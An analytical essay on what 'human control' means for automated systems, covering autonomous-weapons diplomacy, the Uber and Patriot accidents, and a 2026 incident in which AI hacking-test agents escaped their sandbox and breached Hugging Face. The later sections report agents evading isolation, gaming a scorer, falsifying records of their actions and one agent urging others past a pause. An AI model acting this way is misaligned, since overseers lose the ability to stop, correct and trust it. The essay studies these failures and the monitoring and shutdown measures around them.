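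- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment.
- Tracing: it is possible to trace what the system does to at least one person, in its design or its use, who understands what it can do and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

Tracking requires that the system would have behaved differently if people had had good reason to want something different. A guard dog that barks at both burglars and the postman tracks its owner's reasons badly, even if she can call it off. Tracing is also needed because a system might do the right thing although nobody in particular is responsible for it.

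### An air-defence battery in 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado aircraft that was returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, the battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer and got no reply, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

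A person made the decision to fire, so there was a human in the loop, but the tracking condition still fails. The commanders had good reason to shoot down missiles and equally good reason to spare allied aircraft. The battery responded to the first reason much too broadly, because its criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide instead of the threat from Iraq, and a Tornado descending to land met those criteria. The battery could respond to the second reason only through the electronic query, and nothing else in the system made up for the missing reply. The crew, who were also part of the system, might have compensated for it, but their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they lacked a full picture of the airspace. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats, not on spotting false alarms.

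It is more doubtful that the tracing condition was met. The crew knew that they could be held responsible for firing, but they didn't know how easily the computer could mistake an aircraft for a missile. Whoever chose the criteria presumably knew how broad they were, but the officers who deployed the battery decided to place it near a friendly airfield without its communications equipment. Those officers may not have known about the criteria. Each group had part of the understanding that tracing requires, but it is not clear that anyone had all of it.

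Suppose instead that the criteria had matched only missiles Iraq possessed, that the battery had received a live picture of all friendly aircraft, and that an officer who understood both had switched it to automatic. The battery would then probably have met both conditions even though nobody approved each launch. The senses of control differ on the separate question of whether a person must also act at the moment force is used.

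A system can also meet one condition without the other. A battery that learned to recognise missiles from examples and never made a mistake would meet the tracking condition, but it would fail the tracing condition if nobody who deployed it understood its limits. If an officer switched the battery on knowing that the criteria were too broad, the deaths would be traceable to him, but the battery would still not track the right reasons.

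These conditions work well for diagnosing an accident but are harder to use in advance. An inspector can count how often a battery misidentifies aircraft in tests, but she can't easily list every reason a decent commander might have in every situation. The "relevant" reasons also have to be moral ones, because otherwise a weapon that carried out a massacre as its commander intended would pass. Someone has to decide which reasons those are, and enemies at war are unlikely to agree.

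### Processes or a hand on the weapon

Roff later objected that many readers had misread "meaningful human control" to mean that a person physically controls a weapon, as if with a joystick. She had meant the processes and rules through which people govern the use of force. The 2016 paper supports her, since it describes control before a conflict through design and training, during it through decisions about attacks, and after it through accountability. Roff and Moyes also allow that for very fast systems, another system or process might intervene instead of a person.

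The wider reading fits how armed forces work. Merel Ekelhof's *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) describes a fighter pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb on coordinates that others have chosen. He may not be able to see the target, and he relies on the analysts, lawyers and commanders who checked it before he took off. The weapon is not autonomous in the relevant sense, yet the pilot alone has little control over the strike, and any meaningful control belongs to the organisation.

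But a state could then point to almost any procedure, such as a training manual or a legal review completed years earlier, and call it human control. Roff and Moyes did not intend that. They were mainly concerned with how people use the weapon, and thought that the rules before and after an attack could support control during it but not replace it. Still, the phrase "control over individual attacks" makes the joystick reading a natural mistake, and referring to decisions instead might have avoided some of the confusion.

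### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

United States policy refers to human judgement. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that a weapon's design allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Senior officials must approve these weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces field them, unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers weapons that operators supervise and use to defend bases or ships against sudden attacks.

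In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, the US government explained its use of the words "appropriate" and "judgment". "Appropriate" is flexible because no fixed level of human judgement suits every weapon and situation. "Judgment" differs from "control" because an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still use no judgement, if she pressed a button by reflex whenever the computer recommended a strike. Article 36 had the same kind of operator in mind when it added "meaningful" to "control". Both consider unthinking approval worthless, but Article 36 called for better control, while the US government decided that "control" was the wrong word.

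The choice between "judgement" and "control" matters most after launch. A commander might send out a loitering munition after studying the area carefully, then learn that a refugee convoy has turned onto the road. A standard of judgement requires only that her decision was sound when she made it, while a standard of control also requires that she can do something about the convoy. Moyes argues that people need control to act on their legal judgements, since the law requires them to cancel attacks that turn out to be unlawful.

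The American position has some basis, because nobody can recall an artillery shell either. But a shell lands within a minute or two, so little can change between the judgement and the explosion, while a munition that searches for a day gives the commander's judgement much more time to go out of date. The directive partly deals with this by requiring weapons to complete their attacks within a time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or ask for more input. American policy therefore includes some control in practice, but the government has resisted an international rule that would make "control" the legal test, which could cast doubt on the legality of weapons it already uses.

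### The Geneva talks up to 2025

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. At the review conference in December 2021, most governments wanted to start negotiating new law. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing this. The conference settled for ten days of further discussion in 2022.

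From 2024 to 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts had the more definite task of formulating elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as positions changed. The November 2024 version included a prohibition on using autonomous weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The phrase combined the campaigners' terms with the US government's and dropped "meaningful".

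Delegations then disagreed about what the compromise meant. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that In den Bosch asked them in May 2025 whether the phrase allowed indirect control in some situations, such as when people exercise control only before the weapon selects its target. They were still arguing about it in September.

The version of 18 December 2025 calls context-appropriate human judgement and control "needed" to ensure that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. States "should" ensure it through measures that include the following:

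- They operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics.
- They make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for example by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- They make sure that the system can't significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention, including through machine learning during use.
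- They make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- They limit the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Several of these measures belong to the other senses of control. Deactivation is a form of shutdown ability, and the rule about mission parameters protects people's power to set goals. None of the measures requires a person to approve a strike. The "and/or" weakens the provision on deactivation, because a munition that nobody can call off would satisfy it by self-destructing after an hour, regardless of what it had already hit. The draft is closer to Kwik's method of limiting the context beforehand than to Article 36's original demand for control over each attack, although a state that limited its weapons tightly enough would end up with something similar.

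### The 2026 text and the review conference

By July 2026, paragraph 36 of a draft report contained a requirement for human judgement and control. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to keep the paragraph and its detailed measures. The ICRC also wanted to keep a provision that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and it asked for two additions.

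One was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. The other, which an earlier version of the rolling text had contained, would have restricted autonomous weapons to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning is a military target only while it does so, and a weapon with the bus on its target list might strike it in the afternoon, when it is full of schoolchildren.

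At the last session, in early September, delegations disagreed over the words "human control". According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation argued for keeping them because otherwise it would be hard to establish who was legally responsible if a weapon's operations led to a war crime. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side-event discussion that week with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

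The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the report's affirmation of the need for human control and judgement, but criticised changes that states including Russia and the United States had insisted on. The final version drops the references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and it covers only international humanitarian law where earlier drafts referred to international law in general. It also drops predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which are roughly the qualities that Article 36 had listed in 2016 as the first element of control. The text therefore calls for human control over a weapon's effects but omits the properties that would make this possible. A state could plausibly argue that the requirement to anticipate a weapon's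 effects already implies these properties, but it could also decide for itself how much predictability was enough.

Even the order of the words seems to have changed. According to that day's automatic transcript, Türkiye's delegate referred to "control and human judgment" a few hours before the adoption, an order in which "human" doesn't clearly apply to "control". She put on record that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026) reported that Nicole van Rooijen, the director of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, nevertheless took the same paragraph to affirm the need for substantial human control and called this the decisive point.

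Russia also says it supports human control. At a preparatory meeting later in September, its delegate called it important for complying with the law, but wanted to leave its "specific forms and methods" to each state and saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. Austria said that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons and asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol, partly to avoid many different national interpretations. The automatic transcript for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* contains both statements. Both governments endorsed human control, but they disagreed about whether anyone outside a state may check how that state interprets it.

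The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference agreed instead that states would "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The expert group will also make recommendations about the instrument's legal nature, so a binding protocol remains possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

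Accounts differ somewhat on who was responsible. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding instrument. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing The Guardian, says that Russia led the opposition and that diplomats thought the American delegates had looked for a compromise. Support for new law has grown a great deal. Human Rights Watch counted 40 countries in favour in 2021, and 76 that supported moving to negotiations in September 2026. In October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution that, according to the ICRC, called for negotiating an instrument. Under the consensus rule, this support was not enough to open negotiations.

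### Cars, operating theatres and other civilian uses

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven meant their two conditions to apply outside war, and researchers in the Netherlands soon tried them on automated cars. In *Meaningful Human Control as Reason-Responsiveness* (2020), Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that a driver has reasons at several levels, such as intending to brake now, planning to overtake a lorry, and wanting to get home without hurting anyone. An ordinary car responds to the most immediate of these. A car that did not respond to her braking but reliably acted on her wish to get home safely might be under more meaningful control than one that followed her every input. The reasons of other people, such as traffic planners, can count too.

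An accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows what the conditions can add. An Uber test car fitted with the company's own automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly, and that its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. The board named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's weak safety culture and poor supervision of its drivers.

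The car failed the tracking condition, since everyone involved had reason to want it to stop for pedestrians wherever they crossed. The tracing condition is harder to assess. Vasquez knew that she was supposed to watch the road, but the people who understood the software's weaknesses worked elsewhere. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system over which they had limited control.

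In medicine, the idea has mostly led to proposals for varying the amount of control. Fanny Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, in *Autonomy in Surgical Robots and Its Meaningful Human Control* (2019), argue that surgeons need different kinds of control depending on how much the robot does by itself. The kind of control needed also depends on the anatomy. Bone stays where the scan showed it, so a surgeon can approve a cutting plan and supervise while the robot works. But soft tissue shifts when the robot touches it, so the plan goes out of date, as a commander's information does while a munition is circling.

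The most general version is *Meaningful Human Control: Actionable Properties for AI System Development* (2023), by Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues. They translate tracking and tracing into four properties that developers could aim for:

- The people and the AI work within an explicitly defined range of morally significant situations.
- They have compatible understandings of the task and of each other.
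- Nobody has more responsibility than their ability and authority to control the system justify.
- There are explicit links between what the AI does and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

Under the third property, the hospital could not hold its buyer responsible for 600 orders a day when she has 48 seconds for each. It would have to give her more time or less responsibility.

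"Meaningful human control" is less clearly defined outside war. The law of war requires commanders to make their judgements for each attack, though it leaves the size of an attack unclear. No comparable law specifies whether a hospital's managers have to judge each order, each contract or each month's purchases. Managers who adopt the standard have to choose the unit themselves, and they will be tempted to choose a large one because it takes less work.

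## Where the senses give different verdicts

Managers who can choose their own unit of control can also choose their own sense of the word, and a system that passes by one sense may fail by another. One way to find out whether any sense implies another is to look for a case that satisfies the first and not the second. Four cases separate most of the senses:

- An army buries an anti-tank mine that has no timer and no radio receiver.
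- Two pilots set an autopilot to hold a height and a heading, and watch the instruments.
- A clerk in a benefits office gets an AI system's recommendation on every claim. No payment goes out until he clicks "approve", and he always clicks it without reading.
- A homeowner hires a builder to put up a garden wall by June for a fixed price, then goes abroad.

The table shows what control the army, the pilots, the clerk and the homeowner have.

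| Case | Shutdown ability | Correction | Goal-setting | Oversight of individual actions | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land mine | No | No | Once, and then never again | No | Disputed |
| Autopilot | Yes | Not in flight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clerk | Yes | No | No | On paper only | No |
| Contractor | Yes | Of the finished work only | Yes | No | Yes, through the builder |

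The army chose the mine's goal when it decided that the mine should destroy any heavy vehicle that crosses a certain spot. Once the mine was laid, the army couldn't change that goal, repair a faulty fuse or call the mine off without sending somebody to dig it up.

The pilots lack control only in the sense of correction. They can disconnect the autopilot or give it a new heading, but they can't fix a fault in its software in flight. The manufacturer can fix it once the aircraft is on the ground, so the verdict depends on who is supposed to have control and when.

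The clerk has only shutdown ability. If he goes home at noon, payments stop. But he doesn't choose the rules for paying claims, he can't change the software, and his control over each payment is nominal. Wood (2026) holds in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that people who defer to an AI adviser in this way are not meaningfully controlling anything, even if they make every final choice.

The homeowner set the goal and can dismiss the builder or make him rebuild a crooked wall, but she doesn't watch him lay the bricks. Few people would say she had lost control of her garden. One reason is that the builder is a person, who uses his own judgement at every step and answers for the result. If she had hired an AI agent on the same terms, the last cell would change to "no" unless somebody else took responsibility for the result. People who compare AI agents to contractors tend to leave out this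 difference.

The clerk's case shows that shutdown ability implies none of the other four senses, but they usually imply shutdown ability. Someone who can change a system's goal at any time can tell it to do nothing, someone who can patch it can make it inactive, and someone who can block each action can block them all. The exceptions mostly involve how quickly people can act. Wood imagines an office thermostat that its owner can adjust only early in the morning, so the owner sets its goal every day but can't stop it at noon. Meaningful human control is the least certain case, because its definitions differ on whether people must be able to intervene after launch. Shutdown ability is therefore close to a minimum requirement for control, which may be why so many people agree on it.

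### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack by running them as agents on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The models lacked some of the safeguards on OpenAI's commercial products, and the test environment was supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, taking actions "that no human directed". OpenAI let two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. The resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

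OpenAI stopped the agents only after the breach was over. OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and activity on the message board then fell towards the end of that period. METR doesn't know why so many runs ended then. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own network, and staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. By 23 July they reported that all work with that family of models had ended. On 29 July they shut down one more version that they had missed. If shutdown means stopping every copy, it took ten days from the alarm.

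OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. Agents left notes for one another in May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity late that month. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the message board, and the people on call advised that stopping it was not required. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Stopping the June run alone would not have prevented the breach, because the agents responsible belonged to tests that started on 7 July. But somebody had noticed the activity by then, so part of the delay came from deciding what to do, whereas in the hospital example most of the time was spent noticing the problem.

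OpenAI's attempt at correction also failed. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, staff rebuilt the affected service, closed the routes they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. Staff had changed the systems around the model but not the model itself. Part of the problem was that training had rewarded some cheating, and OpenAI's later reviews found that this kind of behaviour had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model. On 25 July OpenAI shut that model down instead of correcting it, ending all training and use.

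For later models, OpenAI plans to train against such behaviour and monitor it more widely. By OpenAI's own figures, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold in early tests when the model ran with ChatGPT's surrounding instructions and software. That is encouraging, but it is another patch.

### Whose goal the agents pursued

OpenAI had told the agents to break into particular pieces of test software to learn how good they were at it, which it could not learn from scores they got by cheating. Some tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198.

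The sources agree that the agents were trying to get passing scores but disagree about why this led them to Hugging Face. OpenAI calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver". METR thinks the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents could produce the answers, but they kept going because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI also describes this mistake in its summary and adds that its version of the scorer made no such check, so continuing did not raise the agents' scores.

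The evidence favours METR's account. Its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, and the agents kept going after they had the answers, which is hard to explain if answers were all they wanted. However, the investigation mostly covered one week, and METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". OpenAI may also be describing the wider pattern of cheating that led to this behaviour.

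Sources also disagree about how to describe the agents' motive. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, a blog post written before METR reported, describes the agents as pursuing an assigned task too hard and in ways their makers did not intend. In a brief quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the UN's scientific panel on AI instead says they pursued "a goal that developers had not assigned", namely cheating and hiding the evidence. According to Cooperativa's *ONU alerta* (2026), the panel called this malicious conduct because the agents identified the actions as unauthorised in their written reasoning, took them anyway and tried to conceal them. OpenAI had said in July that there was no malicious intent (Fortune, 2026).

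The panel is right that the agents were not simply confused about the rules, though "malicious" may be the wrong word for agents that apparently had nothing against Hugging Face. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another refused to take part, according to a passage a reader quoted in a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of METR's report on the forum LessWrong.

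Under any of these explanations, OpenAI did not have control in the goal-setting sense. The agents' motive matters more for deciding what to fix. If they were trying to get answers, developers could keep answers out of reach. If they were trying to pass by any means, developers would have to change what training rewards and give agents an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible. Even that might not be enough, because some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and information for the group.

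### Who watched and who answers

No person approved the individual steps. OpenAI had software that monitored agents' written reasoning, but according to its technical report, this monitoring had focused on coding work inside the company rather than on research tests. Some agents did seek approval, as they would at an approval gate, but from other agents rather than a person. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. According to OpenAI, another then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

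Putting a person there would have been hard, because the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. At three minutes each, one reviewer would need 583 six-hour working days. Automatic checks look more promising. OpenAI offers customers a second model that reviews risky actions. It was not running during the tests, but in preliminary experiments with transcripts from the incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions.

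It is harder to say who is accountable for the breach. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and has published a long account of its failures, but knowledge inside the company was scattered, as it was among the people responsible for the Patriot battery. A team had seen the agents communicating in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI now plans to clarify who may decide to pause or end an activity after such an incident, which suggests that this had not been clear enough. Meeting the tracing condition would require somebody who understood what the agents could do and had the authority to stop them.

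Outsiders can only partly check OpenAI's account. METR took no payment for the work, but OpenAI set the dates, could remove non-public information, and excluded its own investigation process from the inquiry. The account of the 27 June decision therefore comes from OpenAI. The investigators acknowledge they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version wanted independent investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident, by law if necessary.

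Talk of agents escaping human control can also draw attention away from people. Salvaggio (2026) made a similar complaint about the panel's earlier report in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, two months before the brief came out. In this case, people chose to run hacking tests on a powerful model with reduced safeguards and to resume them after the outage.

### Whether the power to stop is enough

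The incident gives some support to the view that the ability to shut AI down is all the control people need. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents' models ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, even while the agents were active on the internet, so OpenAI could have halted every agent on any day. The damage that Hugging Face disclosed was also limited. According to Scientific American, the company said the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but the company had found no evidence of changes to its public models.

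On this view, OpenAI only needed to use its switch sooner. The agents reached the internet on 8 July and first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, so the company had about three days to act. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

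The opposing argument is that this margin will not last. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, accepts that people stopped the activity, but its summary says this does not demonstrate that they will keep control over more capable agents. A person with an off-switch also needs accurate information to know when to use it, which is the vigilance that Carey and Everitt's proof requires. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI maintains that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but a company that relies on an off-switch needs to know whether they do.

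Drills could settle much of this. A developer could release misbehaving agents into a copy of its systems without warning the staff on call, then compare the time staff take to halt the last copy with the time the agents need to do something irreversible. Shutdown ability would be enough to prevent that kind of harm if staff were faster nearly every time, including against each new model, but not if the agents got faster and the staff did not. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it had already seen that incident when it improved the monitoring. A surprise test with behaviour that the monitors' designers had not seen would be much stronger evidence.

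### Whether a person must act at the moment of decision

Article 36 wants a person's judgement to govern each attack. Wood agrees that people must control their weapons but thinks this demand is "a ban in disguise". It would rule out missile defences that have to react without waiting for a person. On a strict reading, he argues, it would also rule out ordinary weapons that scatter several warheads, since nobody can foresee the exact conditions where each one lands. It would rule out the anti-tank mine in the table too, though Wood does not think such mines are inherently wrong.

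Wood's alternative is control in advance. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon will follow, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and argues that people need to be in the policy loop. A commander can limit what a weapon attacks through her choice of hardware, since a drone with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. She can also choose where and when to use it. Wood gives the example of a weapon that finds tanks by radar, sound and vibration but can't tell them from bulldozers. She could keep it out of farming areas, or send it at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be on their vehicles but enemy tanks would still be in the field. She can also require matching readings from several sensors before it fires, or load a list of markings that it must not strike.

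Each limit rules out some possible outcomes. If the commander understands the weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do, Wood says it extends her will, and he counts it as under meaningful human control even though nobody can call it back. The clerk in the table, by contrast, has offloaded his will to the software. Wood thinks such advisory systems can be a greater moral hazard than autonomous weapons.

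Article 36 would agree about the clerk. The disagreement is about how long a judgement stays valid, as with the refugee convoy that turned onto the road. An army that laid a mine thirty years ago does not know who drives over it today. Wood accepts that people have to take more precautions as the time and distance between release and impact increase, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

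He is less convincing when he argues that the commander differs in kind from the clerk because she has to consider the whole engagement before she launches anything. Limits set in advance express human judgement only if a person has thought about them, and if the weapon's software proposed a search area, a time limit and a list of targets, she could accept them unread as easily as the clerk approves his payments.

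The Hugging Face incident is also relevant to this dispute. OpenAI had set limits in advance, including no open access to the internet and no contact between the agents, and the agents got past them. This is a good reason not to rely on advance limits alone for capable AI agents. The argument is weaker for weapons, because a missile can't get past its fuel limit the way hacking agents can get past a software barrier. Wood's test would exclude the agents anyway, since OpenAI did not foresee what they would do.

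Armed forces could test part of the disagreement in exercises. They could run the same mission many times, sometimes with only advance limits and sometimes with the same limits plus a person who can call the weapon off, and count how often the weapon picks a wrong target as the area and duration grow. If the person made no difference at any duration, that would support Wood. If the person made no difference at 20 minutes but a large difference at six hours, that would support a strict time limit. No exercise could settle Article 36's moral premise, which doesn't depend on how often machines make mistakes.

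### Whether people need control over the AI or only over outcomes

Under Chin and colleagues' definition, people can control an outcome without controlling the AI, as in the example of the hospital with a basement full of gloves. The Hugging Face incident contains a real example. Hugging Face limited the outcome although it had no power over OpenAI's agents and at first didn't know whose they were. It detected the intrusion, announced it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alarm, and had already replaced two of the stolen credentials when OpenAI contacted it about them.

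Wood takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that people can never fully control outcomes, only the actions and processes they set in motion. If control required fully controlling outcomes, a gust of wind that moved a bullet would be enough to end it. On his view, a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing controls the grenade, even if it also kills a civilian he didn't know was there. Wood says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air also controls the gun, but uses that control in a grossly negligent way.

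His view is useful for assigning blame, because the man with the gun can't excuse himself by saying he didn't choose where the bullets landed. But it doesn't tell the neighbours whether a bullet will come through their roof. Under this view, a company could in a sense control its AI agents while having little idea what they would do to anyone else. Wood does require that users can foresee the results reasonably well, so outcomes still matter.

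Looking only at outcomes can mislead, because a good outcome in a single incident may be luck. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune. The damage might have been much worse if it had been, since the agents had administrator-level access to some of the company's systems. Hugging Face's defences helped, but the agents' narrow focus on exam scores probably did too.

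Whether people try to control agents or outcomes affects where they spend their money. Developers can invest in making agents obedient, and everyone else can invest in passwords, backups and spare suppliers. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to have comparable hacking abilities soon. Nobody will be able to stop or correct every copy of a published model, so people will need some control over outcomes whatever developers do. But if agents become much better at attacking than people are at defending, protecting outcomes will depend on controlling the agents.

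Comparing many incidents would make it clearer which of these matters more, by showing whether the harm depended mostly on how quickly the operator intervened or on how well the victims had prepared. Nobody has that information yet. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, such failures don't always stay inside one firm or one state, and anyone who looks only at their own incidents will miss some of the patterns.

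## What governments, summits and campaigns have called for

On 21 September 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach of Hugging Face, 22 political leaders declared in the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" that AI must remain under human control. They asked governments to share reports of AI failures, which would make patterns easier to see. They also asked for testing, common standards and perhaps a new international institution. None of their specific requests is for the power to stop, correct or direct an AI system.

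### The leaders' call

In the English text that the President of the Republic of Finland published, "control" appears once in the title and once in the body. Forms of "manage" appear three times, mostly in reference to risks. The leaders want AI to remain under "human direction, oversight and control". "Direction" fits setting goals. "Oversight" could mean that people watch what a system does, but when the leaders call to "strengthen oversight" in the previous sentence, they probably mean that governments should watch companies. If "control" adds anything to the other two words, it is probably the power to stop or correct a system, but the text doesn't make this clear.

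The word "remain" implies that people have control now, but a few lines earlier the leaders note that AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The co-chairs of the UN's scientific panel on AI went further in July. In their letter introducing the panel's first report, as quoted by Salvaggio, they wrote that humans "do not control these systems".

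The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. Testing can show whether a model shuts down on request, but it doesn't give anyone a way to shut it down. A duty to test before deployment would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was testing an unreleased model when it happened. The duty would have to come with rules on how to test safely.

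It is also unclear who would make the testing mandatory, since a company can't impose a legal duty on itself. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call isn't binding, creates no testing regime and doesn't specify the capability thresholds it mentions.

Sharing reports of serious incidents would probably improve control over actual systems more than the other requests would. The hospital's staff would notice fake payments sooner if another hospital using the same agent had warned them. Hugging Face announced that its systems had been broken into three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off, so a shared reporting system might have alerted OpenAI sooner.

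The leaders also want UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross a threshold. Støre, Norway's prime minister, launched the call with Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. He compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026). The agency's inspectors check that governments don't divert nuclear material to weapons, but they can't turn off a reactor. A similar body for AI could check whether a developer is able to halt every copy of a model, which would be much better than taking the developer's word. But someone would first have to write a standard for what to check, and the sentence on control would give them little guidance.

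Støre and Stubb have explained the call in more specific terms than its text uses. Støre told the Norwegian news agency NTB that companies should have routines for internal control and inspection, and should be able to stop dangerous development and warn about it. This is close to shutdown ability, except that the company would be halting its own research and not necessarily a running system. According to enikos.gr's *AI*, Stubb told Politico that the message was the need for human intervention, which sounds more like oversight of individual actions. Neither stopping nor intervening appears in the text they published. In a press release from Finland's president, Støre adds that development must move at a pace that lets people keep control of it, but the call doesn't ask anyone to slow down.

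The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call and praised the proposal for an institution, but his post, reproduced in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026), mentions human control only as part of the call's title. On 13 November, after the call, Norway's government set up a fast-working expert group to assess what AI means for the country's basic security interests, according to Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser* (2026).

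### One sentence in several languages

The Finnish title calls for the *hallinta* of the most advanced AI models, a word that can mean control, command or management. The Finnish press release uses it in more than one of these senses. The models must stay in humankind's *hallinta*, meaning control, while the *hallinta* of the risks, which is ordinary Finnish for risk management, requires political action. English uses a separate word for each sense. Managing a risk is a much weaker demand than controlling a machine. For example, a hospital can manage the risk of a dishonest purchasing agent by buying insurance, which gives it no control over the agent.

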